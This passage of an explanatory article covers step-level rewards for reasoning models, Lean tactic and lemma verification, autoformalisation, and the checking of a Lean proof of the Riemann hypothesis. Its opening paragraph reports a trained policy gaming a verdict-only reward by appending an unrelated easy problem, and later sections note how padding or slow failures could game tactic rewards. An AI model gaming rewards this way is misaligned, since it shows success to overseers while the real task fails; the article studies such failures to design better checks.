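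The policy also exploited verdict-only rewards. After failing a problem about a woman's walking speed, it added an unrelated matrix multiplication and solved that correctly. The PRM judged the second problem and gave full marks. Accuracy on real problems fell almost to zero while the training reward reached its maximum. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one marked answer with nothing after it, a rule a simple program can enforce.

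Checking against known answers would have exposed the matrix trick, the empty replies and the endless planning, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that having answers for a minority of problems may be enough. But an answer check also accepts correct answers with faulty reasoning, and it doesn't detect when the policy stops writing steps that anyone could check. The *ExpRL* policy passed that test while its markers disappeared. Plotting the average number and length of steps during training would have shown the change, and it takes almost no effort.

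## What does a proof assistant's verdict on each tactic add?

Several of those exploits worked because a trained model gave high scores to text that didn't deserve them, such as a polite phrase or a plan that never ended. Lean runs each tactic instead of estimating whether it looks right. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic either fails or succeeds with a list of new goals, which may be empty.

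False alarms therefore don't accumulate with proof length the way they do when a language model checks each step. A valid proof with 100 tactics passes as reliably as one with ten, provided Lean finishes in the time allowed. But Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid at that point in the proof, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion.

### What Lean reports

Suppose a model has to prove that a real number n equals 6 if 60(20 − n) − 30n = 660, and it makes the same algebra mistake as in the wage problem. It uses `linarith`, a tactic that looks for a proof by adding up multiples of known equations and inequalities.

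| Tactic | What it attempts | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | Assumes the wage equation and names it h | Accepted, new goal: n = 6 |
| `have h1 : 1200 - 30*n = 660 := by linarith` | Claims the faulty equation and tries to derive it from h | Error at `linarith` |
| `have h2 : n = 18 := by linarith` | Derives n = 18 from h1 | Accepted, goal still n = 6 |
| `linarith` | Derives n = 6 from h | Accepted, no goals left |

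Lean accepts three of the four tactics, but the proof fails, and the error has an exact location. Lean then treats h1 as a known fact even though nothing proves it, so the third tactic applies correct algebra to a false equation.

Whether Lean reports further errors after a faulty step can depend on how the model wrote that step. On Lean's discussion forum, van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, compared two versions of a claim whose proof failed. Lean accepted the next tactic when the failed proof was a nested block of tactics, but rejected the same tactic when the failed proof was a single expression, because there were supposedly no goals left to solve.

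An error message can also show what is wrong. In an example from *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model tries to prove that an irrational number times a non-zero rational number is irrational. Lean reports a mismatch at line 24. The model has shown that the rational number is non-zero as a real number, but the lemma it cites requires the number to be non-zero as a rational. Few mathematicians would call that a mistake. Given the message, the model corrects the proof.

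### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

A valid tactic can replace a provable goal with one that can't be proved. If the goal in the wage problem were to show that n = 6 or n = 18, the tactic `right` would change the goal to n = 18. Lean would accept this because proving n = 18 would prove the original goal, but the new goal is false.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives a longer example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to show that any function f on the integers satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b is either zero everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. Lean accepted every step before `omega`. The substitutions were correct, but they gave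 facts about f only at particular numbers, while the theorem is about every integer.

Some accepted tactics do nothing. One failed proof that Kim and Yun print ends with `assumption` nine times in a row, joined by an operator that runs a tactic on each goal the previous one leaves. According to the Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language*, the tactic after the operator doesn't run if there are no new goals, and here there were none. The model that wrote this proof wasn't rewarded for individual tactics, so the padding didn't increase its reward. Padding would increase the reward of a policy that was, and such a policy could also use `try`, which succeeds even if the tactic inside it fails.

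### How much one tactic does

Tactics differ greatly in how much work they do. `intro` just names a variable or an assumption. `nlinarith`, which proves some inequalities involving squares and products, may run a long search. According to the description in its source code, quoted in Aniva (2024), `nlinarith` adds the fact that the square is at least zero for every squared term in the input. It also multiplies every pair of known comparisons, so ten comparisons produce at least 45 products. It then runs `linarith` on the enlarged list.

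If `nlinarith` fails, its search found no proof, but the claim may still be true. One problem in Kim and Yun's comparison requires showing that x < 45/8. The original model called `nlinarith` too early and got an error. The model trained with tactic rewards established some intermediate facts first, and its proof passed. An error on a smaller tactic is easier to interpret. For example, `rw` replaces one expression with another, and it usually fails because the expression to be replaced isn't in the goal.

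A policy can also pack several tactics into one command. `repeat` runs a tactic until it fails, and `first` tries several until one works. The number of tactics in a proof therefore depends partly on how a program reads Lean's records. The record that Ji and colleagues print for a proof with three tactics (`intro`, `rw` and `ring`) has four entries, because the fact inside the `rw` command gets its own entry.

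### Training on the verdicts

Kim and Yun turned Lean's verdicts into training rewards. Their policies have 7 billion parameters and write complete proofs without any explanation in ordinary language. For each theorem, the policy writes four proofs, and a program lists the tactics in each by their position in the text. Every tactic then gets a score:

- 1 if the whole proof passes
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
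- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

The four tactics in the wage proof score −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The last two get the larger penalty even though Lean accepted them, because they continue a proof that was already broken.

The program subtracts the share of the four proofs that passed, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `have`, so the extra credit or blame falls on the choice of tactic. Suppose two of the four proofs pass, which gives GRPO advantages of +1 and −1:

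| Tactic | Calculation | Advantage at its first token |
|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | 1 + (1 − 0.5) | 1.50 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −1 + (−0.05 − 0.5) | −1.55 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −1 + (−0.1 − 0.5) | −1.60 |

In such a group, Lean's verdict on the individual tactic changes the advantage by only 0.05. The rest of the adjustment repeats the verdict on the whole proof, with extra weight on the tactic's name. The individual verdicts matter more when all four proofs fail, because GRPO alone would then give every token an advantage of zero. This method gives the first tokens −0.05 or −0.1 instead.

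The team tested on MiniF2F, which has 244 problems, mostly from competitions, and ProofNet, which has 186 undergraduate problems. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 proofs passes. The table shows the results for one policy, STP-Lean, with standard deviations.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| Outcome rewards only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
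| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Both, without the first-error rule | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |

On MiniF2F, tactic rewards barely helped on their own, but adding them to outcome rewards raised the score by 1.3 points, or about three problems. The standard deviations are around half a point, but they probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model, since all the results come from each model's final version. Repeating the training could produce larger differences.

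On ProofNet, no version beat the original model with 64 samples, though with 32 the combined method scored 18.6%, up from 17.2% before training. The other policy, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained even less on MiniF2F. It solved 57.8% of the problems with both rewards and 57.4% with outcome rewards alone, a difference of one problem.

The last row of the table is the most direct test of Lean's tactic verdicts. In that version, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so the location of the error doesn't affect the reward. It still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, and with 32 samples it did slightly better than the full method (57.7% against 57.1%). It also scored higher than the version that used the verdicts without the first-error rule, although that difference is within the spread. On ProofNet, knowing where the error was seems to have helped by about one point, or two problems.

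Much of the MiniF2F gain may therefore come from putting extra weight on the tactic's name rather than from knowing which tactic failed. The score did depend on which tokens got the credit. Spreading it over all of a tactic's tokens gave 57.8%, about the same as with outcome rewards alone, and putting it on the last token gave 57.5%.

Large tactics also caused a problem because their long searches can run out of time. Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof, and a proof that took longer scored zero on both rewards. Each tactic in a timed-out proof therefore scored 0, while a valid tactic in a proof that failed quickly scored −0.05, so the model could in principle gain by failing slowly. Average proof length stayed stable during training, so there is no obvious sign that the model did this, but a short proof can also be slow. A 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple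 proofs often exceeded it.

Kim and Yun didn't compare Lean's verdicts with those of a trained PRM because they knew of no large set of labelled Lean steps to train one on. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much exact verdicts improve training compared with estimated ones.

### Bonuses for successful proofs

Ji and colleagues also tried to get more out of Lean's records, with less success. Their 7-billion-parameter policy reasons in ordinary language and writes a proof. If Lean returns an error, the policy reads the message and tries again. Training with a reward based only on success or failure raised its 32-sample MiniF2F score from 63.1% to 68.4%. They then added bonuses one at a time, each given only for successful proofs.

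| Bonus | What it measures | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.4% |
| Tactic count | Number of tactics in the proof | 69.2% |
| Automation | Average of preset ratings for how powerful each tactic is | 68.0% |
| Goals closed | For each tactic, 1 − (goals after ÷ goals before), or zero if that is negative | 67.2% |

These differences amount to about two problems gained in one case, one lost in another and three lost in the third, and Ji and colleagues report no spread for them. It is also unclear what the tactic-count bonus rewarded. The paper describes it as favouring proofs with fewer tactics, but the formula adds the raw count, which would favour longer proofs. With the sign reversed, a correct proof with ten tactics would score 1 − 10 = −9, lower than a failed one, so the team presumably also rescaled the count.

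The bonuses apply only to successful proofs, so they reward one style of correct proof over another. Unlike Kim and Yun's scores, they give the policy no information about where a failed proof went wrong.

The goals-closed formula also shows why counting goals is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a proof splits its goal into two cases and then solves each one. The split raises the number of goals from one to two and scores zero. Solving the first case scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and solving the second scores 1. The split gets no credit even if finding it was the hard part and solving the cases was routine.

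### Program proofs and mathematics

How often this happens depends on the subject. In *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026), AI agents prove that Rust programs do what their specifications require, after an automatic translation into Lean. The paper classifies the tactics in Claude Opus 5.5's successful proofs and, for comparison, those in a research-level proof by GPT-6 Astra about equations that describe fluid flow.

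| Kind of tactic | Program proofs | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting goals and cases | 27.6% | 11.8% |
| Introducing assumptions, definitions and intermediate claims | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Simplifying and rewriting | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Closing a goal | 11.2% | 19.7% |
| Mathematical decision procedures, such as `linarith` | 9.8% | 12.1% |

A proof about a program has to cover what happens in each branch and loop, so tactics that split goals are more than twice as common in the program proofs. These tactics would usually score zero if scored by the number of goals they close. Some of the difference in frequency may come from how the two models write proofs, since a different model wrote each kind.

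Proof length is uneven too. In eight of the nine categories of program, the median theorem needed 8 to 10 tactics, but the longest tenth of proofs, mostly for theorems about loops and recursion, contained 48.5% of all tactics. A reward or penalty for each tactic would therefore have much of its effect on a small share of theorems.

### Estimating the distance to a proof

*TacticZero* (2021) rewarded progress more directly, in a proof assistant called HOL4. The policy got 0.1 for creating new subgoals, 0.2 for solving one and −0.1 for anything else. A complete proof added 5 or 15, depending on difficulty, and a failed attempt subtracted 5, partly to discourage progress that was irrelevant to the theorem. The penalty might not always be enough. A policy that alternated between creating and solving subgoals for all 50 permitted steps would collect 25 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.2 = 7.5, and keep 2.5 after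 the penalty. A proof would earn more, but a policy that can't find one could learn to do this instead.

Another approach is to predict how much of the proof remains. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a search program to find proofs, took the shortest one for each theorem, and labelled each point along it with the number of tactics left. They then trained a model to predict that number. Its predictions were off by 3.15 tactics on average when it saw the tactics used so far, and by 5.08 when it saw only Lean's current goals. The goals alone evidently leave out a good deal about how far along a proof is. Using the predictions to guide a search gave a 3.8% improvement over a baseline that proved 41.4% of theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

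The number of remaining tactics also depends on how much each tactic does. After `intro h`, a prover that calls `linarith` needs one more tactic to finish the wage theorem, while a prover that writes out each algebraic move needs several. Like a rollout label, the prediction estimates how far a particular prover is from finishing.

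## What changes when proofs are checked lemma by lemma?

A lemma usually covers more reasoning than a tactic, and Lean can check how lemmas fit together before anyone has proved them. The usual way to do this is a proof sketch. Its author states a few lemmas, writes `sorry` where each lemma's proof should go, and derives the theorem from them. Lean temporarily treats `sorry` as a proof, so it can check the derivation while the lemmas are still open. A sketch for the wage problem might look like this:

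```
theorem missed_days (n : ℝ) (h : 60*(20 - n) - 30*n = 660) : n = 6 := by
  have h1 : 1200 - 90*n = 660 := sorry
  have h2 : 90*n = 540 := sorry
  linarith
```

Lean accepts this with a warning that the proof is incomplete. At this point, it has confirmed only that the theorem holds if both lemmas do.

A false lemma can get through this check, and can even make the derivation easier. Suppose h1 contains the algebra slip and reads 1200 − 30n = 660. The wage equation gives n = 6, but the false lemma gives n = 18. Lean can derive anything from this contradiction, so it would accept the sketch for n = 6 and also one for n = 7. The slip shows up only when someone tries to prove h1 from the wage equation. That proof fails because the wage equation holds at n = 6, where h1 becomes 1020 = 660.

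### Sketching, proving and splitting again

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, built a system around such sketches. It combines a prover, which is a model trained to write Lean, with a reasoner, which is a general model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cycle has six stages:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If they all fail, the reasoner looks up useful theorems in Mathlib, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean sketch. Lean checks the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors.
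3. The reasoner copies out each lemma as a separate theorem, along with the hypotheses it needs.
4. It replaces each `sorry` in the sketch with a call to the matching theorem, and Lean checks the result.
5. The prover makes four attempts at each lemma. If they fail, the reasoner judges whether the lemma is true. If it thinks so, it tries to write a short proof itself.
6. The system puts any lemma that is still unproved through the same cycle, up to five levels deep.

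One competition problem asks for the positive whole number n that makes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n a whole number. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, failed to prove the answer, 42, in over 8,000 attempts. Hilbert proved it with one round of splitting. Its main lemmas were:

- the sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n)
- 42n divides 41n + 42
- if 41n + 42 = k × 42n, then k = 1

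If k = 1, then n = 42. The second lemma takes the first as a hypothesis, so the prover can work on it without waiting for a proof of the first. The second lemma's proof is the longest of the three, although a mathematician would hardly count the lemma as a step. A fraction is a whole number exactly when its denominator divides its numerator, but the Lean proof has to convert between several kinds of number to use that fact.

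Hilbert proved all but two of the 244 MiniF2F problems (99.2%) using the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2. That prover alone solved 74.6% with four attempts per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, which draws its problems from an undergraduate competition, Hilbert solved 462 of 660 (70.0%), and the prover alone solved 86 of 644 (13.4%). These scores are from September 2025. The PutnamBench comparison favors Hilbert because its team retried problems many times without tracking how much computation they used.

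Other provers also use lemmas. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from theorems split into subgoals, but it writes whole proofs when tested. Varambally and colleagues report that its largest version solved 88.9% of MiniF2F and 7.1% of PutnamBench. Seed-Prover, a proprietary system, did slightly better than Hilbert on MiniF2F (99.6%) and much worse on PutnamBench (50.4%).

The gain from splitting depends heavily on which model writes the sketch. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reasoner, Hilbert solved 13.3% of PutnamBench, about the same as the prover alone.

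Most of the benefit on MiniF2F came from the first two levels of splitting, which brought the score to 98.4%. With three more levels, the system solved two more problems. When the team stopped the reasoner from proving lemmas itself, the system had to split more deeply to reach similar scores. The right size for a lemma therefore depends on the prover, much as the best claim size in fact-checking depended on the verifier.

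### Why splitting saves so much searching

Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, give a simple model of the saving. If a prover has b choices at each move and the proof takes L moves, a full search covers about

bᴸ

sequences. If r independent lemmas need L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ moves, and these add up to L, the cost is instead

b^L₁ + b^L₂ + … + b^Lᵣ

This sum is smallest when the lemmas are equally long, which gives r × b^(L/r). The table uses four choices per move (b = 4) and a proof of 12 moves (L = 12).

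| How the proof divides | Calculation | Sequences to search |
|---|---|---|
| No lemmas | 4¹² | 16,777,216 |
| Lemmas of 2, 2 and 8 moves | 4² + 4² + 4⁸ | 65,568 |
| Three lemmas of 4 moves | 3 × 4⁴ | 768 |
| Six lemmas of 2 moves | 6 × 4² | 96 |
| Twelve lemmas of 1 move | 12 × 4 | 48 |

The smallest lemmas look best in the last row because the model doesn't count the work of finding them, but anyone who can state all twelve has practically written the proof already. The model also assumes that every move offers the same number of choices, that the prover searches blindly, that the lemmas are true, and that splitting adds no moves. Still, splitting can help even if many splits fail. At 768 sequences per set, a system could try almost 22,000 different sets of three lemmas before it had searched as much as the undivided proof requires.

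The second row shows why one hard lemma can spoil a split. Zhang and colleagues' system, Quarry, therefore ranks each proposed split by its hardest lemma. It works in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, where `Admitted` plays the role of `sorry`. A language model proposes several splits and Rocq discards those that don't yield the theorem. A small model then predicts how hard each lemma will be from 28 simple features, such as the length of its goal and the number of hypotheses. Quarry tries only the top-ranked split by default. It proves the lemmas with CoqHammer, a tool that translates goals for external theorem provers, and splits those that CoqHammer can't prove. (CoqHammer doesn't search tactic by tactic, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly, though its cost also grows faster than the size of the goal.)

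In one example, the task is to show that deleting a certain node from a network doesn't change the largest number of connections any node has. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and Rocq rejected them all. All eight had the right plan, which was to show that the new maximum is both at most and at least the old one, but they failed on details such as citing lemmas that don't exist. Quarry used the same plan with four lemmas, split three of them further, and finished the proof. On three sets of problems, with ten minutes for each theorem, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the strongest alternative.

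### Rejecting bad lemmas early

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model both to propose lemmas and to prove them. Its task is to show in Lean that programs meet their specifications. A set of proposed lemmas gets the score

S = v × (1 − D ÷ d)

where d is the number of operators in the original goal and D is a combined figure for the lemmas, close to the count for the largest one. The factor v is 1 if Lean can derive the goal from the lemmas and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them. Otherwise it is 0. The score can't fall below zero. The derivation also has to use every lemma, which the wage sketch wouldn't satisfy, because its last line can prove n = 6 directly from h.

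One program finds the only number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. Its original goal has 18 operators, and the two proposed lemmas have 7 and 8. If only the larger lemma counted, the score would be 1 − 8/18 = 0.56.

Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty, since some of the hardest theorems have short statements, but it worked well on these programs. An earlier form of the score separated proved from unproved tasks with an AUROC of 0.90 on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks.

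Bad splits were common even after training. Lean rejected 45% to 59% of splits, depending on the test set, because the derivation failed. Random testing found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of complete runs, and the system discarded those runs before attempting any proofs.

The system proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, using 8 to 17 lemmas per proof on average. The best alternative proved 23.8%, but it didn't have the same computing budget. A test with other models suggests that the lemmas themselves helped. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the Verina tasks when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2 Pro first split the goals into lemmas.

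### When a lemma resists proof

A failed tactic shows exactly where a proof fails, as `linarith` did in the faulty wage proof. A failed lemma covers more text, but it is a mathematical claim that a person or a model can judge without reading the attempted proof. The lemma may be false, lack a hypothesis, or be true but too hard for the prover.

| What the system observes | What that shows | What it does next |
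|---|---|---|
| A tactic returns an error | This command fails on this goal | Repairs the command |
| Lean rejects the sketch | The derivation doesn't work as written | Repairs the sketch |
| Random testing finds a counterexample | The lemma is false as stated | Discards the split |
| A model judges the lemma false or badly stated | The lemma probably needs changing | Rewrites the sketch using the model's explanation |
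| Proof attempts fail, and no check finds a fault | The lemma may be too hard, or false in a way the checks missed | Splits the lemma again |

A missing hypothesis usually makes a lemma false, and the counterexample can show what is missing. In the earlier example of a missing case, the claim that x² = 3x implies x = 3 fails at x = 0, which suggests adding the condition that x isn't zero. The corrected lemma is true, but it no longer implies that 3 is the only solution. Lean would reject a sketch that drew that conclusion from it, which can expose the missing case before anyone proves the lemmas.

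Random testing is less useful when a lemma's hypotheses rarely hold. To refute the faulty wage lemma, a test would have to pick exactly n = 6. Hilbert relies on the reasoner's judgement instead. Varambally and colleagues report that the reasoner often catches missing hypotheses and problems caused by Lean's number types. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0.

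The reasoner can be wrong, like any other model judging a step, but its mistakes only waste computation and can't make a false theorem pass. If it approves a false lemma, the system searches for a proof that doesn't exist. If it rejects a true one, it rewrites a sketch that might have worked. Hilbert calls the prover first partly to avoid these mistakes, since a proof that Lean accepts shows that the lemma is true.

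*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a system for proofs about computer scheduling, gives each lemma to a separate agent. If an agent fails, it reports what went wrong and what information it lacked. The main agent then splits that lemma further and keeps every proof that has already succeeded. One failed lemma leaves the proofs of the others intact, unlike the first error in an ordinary solution, but a proof that assumes the failed lemma may become useless.

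### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No step size helps if the theorem misstates the problem. In the misread wage solution, the student could state in Lean that 60 × 20 − 30n = 660 implies n = 18. That is true, and `linarith` proves it in one command. Writing out each algebraic step, or making each one a lemma, would give the same wrong answer to the original question.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret computer-checked proofs, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement. Because it is false, no proof of it would pass, so trying to prove it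 might expose the mistake. If the statement were true but weaker than intended, a proof could pass without exposing the mistake.

Random testing also can't detect an error when a program meets a specification that is itself wrong. Li and colleagues ran it on the lemmas and the 427 main theorems. It disproved 47 of the main theorems, which means that those 47 programs didn't meet their specifications as written.

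Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary of that conjecture.

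Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof goes through.

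Misstated lemmas inside a complete proof are much less dangerous. A false lemma can't be proved, and a true lemma that isn't what the author meant still has to support the rest of the derivation. A person who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the lemmas and read the main statement, its definitions and any assumptions left unproved.

### What people had to read in the Riemann proof

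The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines.

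The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked four things:

- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people reported that it did.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
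- **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check. All the files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them on a second check. Another kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. The theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, and any `sorry` left in the proof would appear as an extra axiom.

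Checking a proof with several kernels is useful because a kernel can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models helped cause a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

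None of these programs can check whether the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person has to read 19 lines to judge that, or 24 with the list of axioms. The lines cover the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a larger family of functions, which the same proof establishes.

Even a statement this short took some care. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives an arbitrary value of about −0.977 there. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis didn't exclude the point 1, so if that value had been 0, the version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians pointed out the problem, and the current version excludes the point.

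The 19 lines also depend on underlying definitions, which the release could have altered. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein found that its theorem statements are identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the proof. The proof had become more than 200 times shorter, but the part people need to read stayed the same length. But the two versions use different releases of Mathlib, and some lower-level definitions differ. Artificial Wasteland notes that nobody had formally checked that the two sets of definitions are equivalent.

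Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true requires much more reading, and lemmas help people with this too. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. It also isolates the final deduction, which Lean's kernel has checked with the hard estimate as an explicit assumption, as in a very large proof sketch. Rubinstein's own explanation, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered assumptions that it doesn't yet prove. The complete Lean proof leaves no such assumptions unproved.

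A later paper, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), extends the method to another family of functions, but it does rely on three published results from outside the paper. Lean has checked the deduction from those results, but not the results themselves. A reader therefore has to check that the Lean versions match the published ones and rely on the original proofs.

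## Can steps written in ordinary language be checked formally one at a time?

Most AI reasoning is in ordinary language, so a proof assistant can check it only after someone or something translates it. This translation is known as autoformalisation. Checking one written step this way takes three stages:

1. A language model translates the step and its premises into a formal statement of the form "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion".
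2. A prover looks for a proof of the statement and, separately, for a proof of its negation.
3. The checker returns "proved" if the first search succeeds, "refuted" if the second does, and "undecided" if neither does.

Take the line with the algebra slip in the wage problem. Its premise is the line before it, and the translation into Lean is

```
example (n : ℝ) (h : 1200 - 60*n - 30*n = 660) :
    1200 - 30*n = 660 := by sorry
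```

To refute this, the prover needs a value of n that makes the premise true and the conclusion false. As with the false lemma in the earlier proof sketch, n = 6 is such a value, so the checker returns "refuted". It returns "proved" for the next line, −30n = −540, because that line follows from the faulty one, so the verdicts show exactly where the error is.

A step-by-step formal check works only if each step gets the right premises. Suppose a student makes the slip but still writes n = 6 at the end. If the last line's premise is the original wage equation, the prover can derive n = 6 without using the faulty line. If the premises include both the wage equation and the faulty line, they contradict each other, and the prover can again derive anything. The misreading is harder to catch because its premise is the question. If the translator misreads the question in the same way, the wrong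 line passes.

### Four ways to divide and connect the steps

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) treats each sentence as a step and translates it for the proof assistant Isabelle. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model split solutions into logical steps, then translates those into Lean. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) turns a written proof into a graph of lemmas, with arrows showing which earlier facts each lemma uses. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks students' proofs from a linear algebra course, divided into the smallest claims that make sense on their own.

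| System | Premises for each step | Steps translated | Steps proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepProof | All earlier steps that passed | Not reported | Every step in 27.9% of solutions, at least one in 49.5% |
| Safe | Whatever the translating model takes from the question and earlier steps | 70.6% | 57.3% |
| ProofFlow | Only the facts that the written proof uses at that point | 93.9% | 74.2% |
| LeanSide | The problem's assumptions and anything the student has declared | 98% of correct steps, 82% of wrong ones | 96% of correct steps with a faithful translation |

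These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the material ranges from school word problems to undergraduate theorems and "translated" means different things. For Safe and ProofFlow, it means Lean accepts the statement as well formed, while for LeanSide it means experts judged the translation faithful.

Hu and colleagues compared sentence-by-sentence checking with translating the whole proof at once. With one attempt and an 8-billion-parameter model, 6.1% of GSM8K solutions passed sentence by sentence and 5.3% passed as a whole. Allowing up to ten retries for each failed step raised the sentence-by-sentence figure to 27.9%. Retries take less work this way because the system keeps the steps that have already passed. But the solutions in this test were all correct, so every failure was a false alarm, and the results don't show how well the method finds errors. Even the best version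 failed to verify 72% of the solutions.

Cabral and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they tested both approaches in Lean on 184 undergraduate theorems. Whole-proof translation produced a valid proof for 14.1% of the theorems, and sentence-by-sentence translation did so for 0.5%. Each translated sentence became a piece of one continuous Lean proof, so one faulty piece stopped all the later ones from compiling.

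ProofFlow avoids this by making each step a separate lemma. It also tested a version that gave each lemma all the earlier ones as premises, which lowered the share of steps proved from 74.2% to 68.1% and let the prover skip the written argument. In one example, the task is to show that the fifth term of a sequence is 17, given that the sequence rises by a constant amount and that its first and third terms are 5 and 11. The written proof works out that the constant is 3, but this version proved the answer without using that step or the three before it. With weaker models, however, the extra premises slightly raised the share proved, from 35.8% to 39.1%.

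### Why "not proved" is weak evidence of an error

A step can fail because it is wrong, because the translation is wrong, or because the prover isn't good enough. ProofFlow tries to separate these causes. A language model first judges whether the translation is faithful. If it is and the proof fails, the system tries to prove the negation. In the best configuration, 46.7% of steps failed:

| Cause of failure | Share of all steps |
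|---|---|
| Translation | 38.9% |
| Prover | 5.6% |
| The written proof | 2.2% |

Only about one failed step in 21 therefore exposed a flaw in the text. These proofs were supposed to be correct, so the share would be higher for reasoning with more mistakes. The flaws were often real mistakes, though. One proof set 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ equal to (a² − b²)(a − b), when it is three times that product.

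The effect of the error rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a share e of steps is wrong, and the prover never proves a wrong step but fails on 15% of sound ones. The share of unproved steps that are wrong is then

e ÷ (e + 0.15 × (1 − e))

The figure is 43% if 10% of steps are wrong, but only 12% if 2% are wrong. A refutation is much stronger evidence, because the prover has shown that the formal statement is false, and this could mislead only if the translation is bad.

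Safe gives each step one of four results: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or proof failed. It doesn't try to refute steps. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 81.2% of those within 16 attempts. (The paper gives the translated share as 72.2%, but its counts give 70.6%.) Proved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps whose proofs failed. This gap is at best a rough measure of how well the check separates sound steps from faulty ones, because some of the steps whose proofs failed were surely sound, and a sound step can belong to a solution that goes wrong elsewhere.

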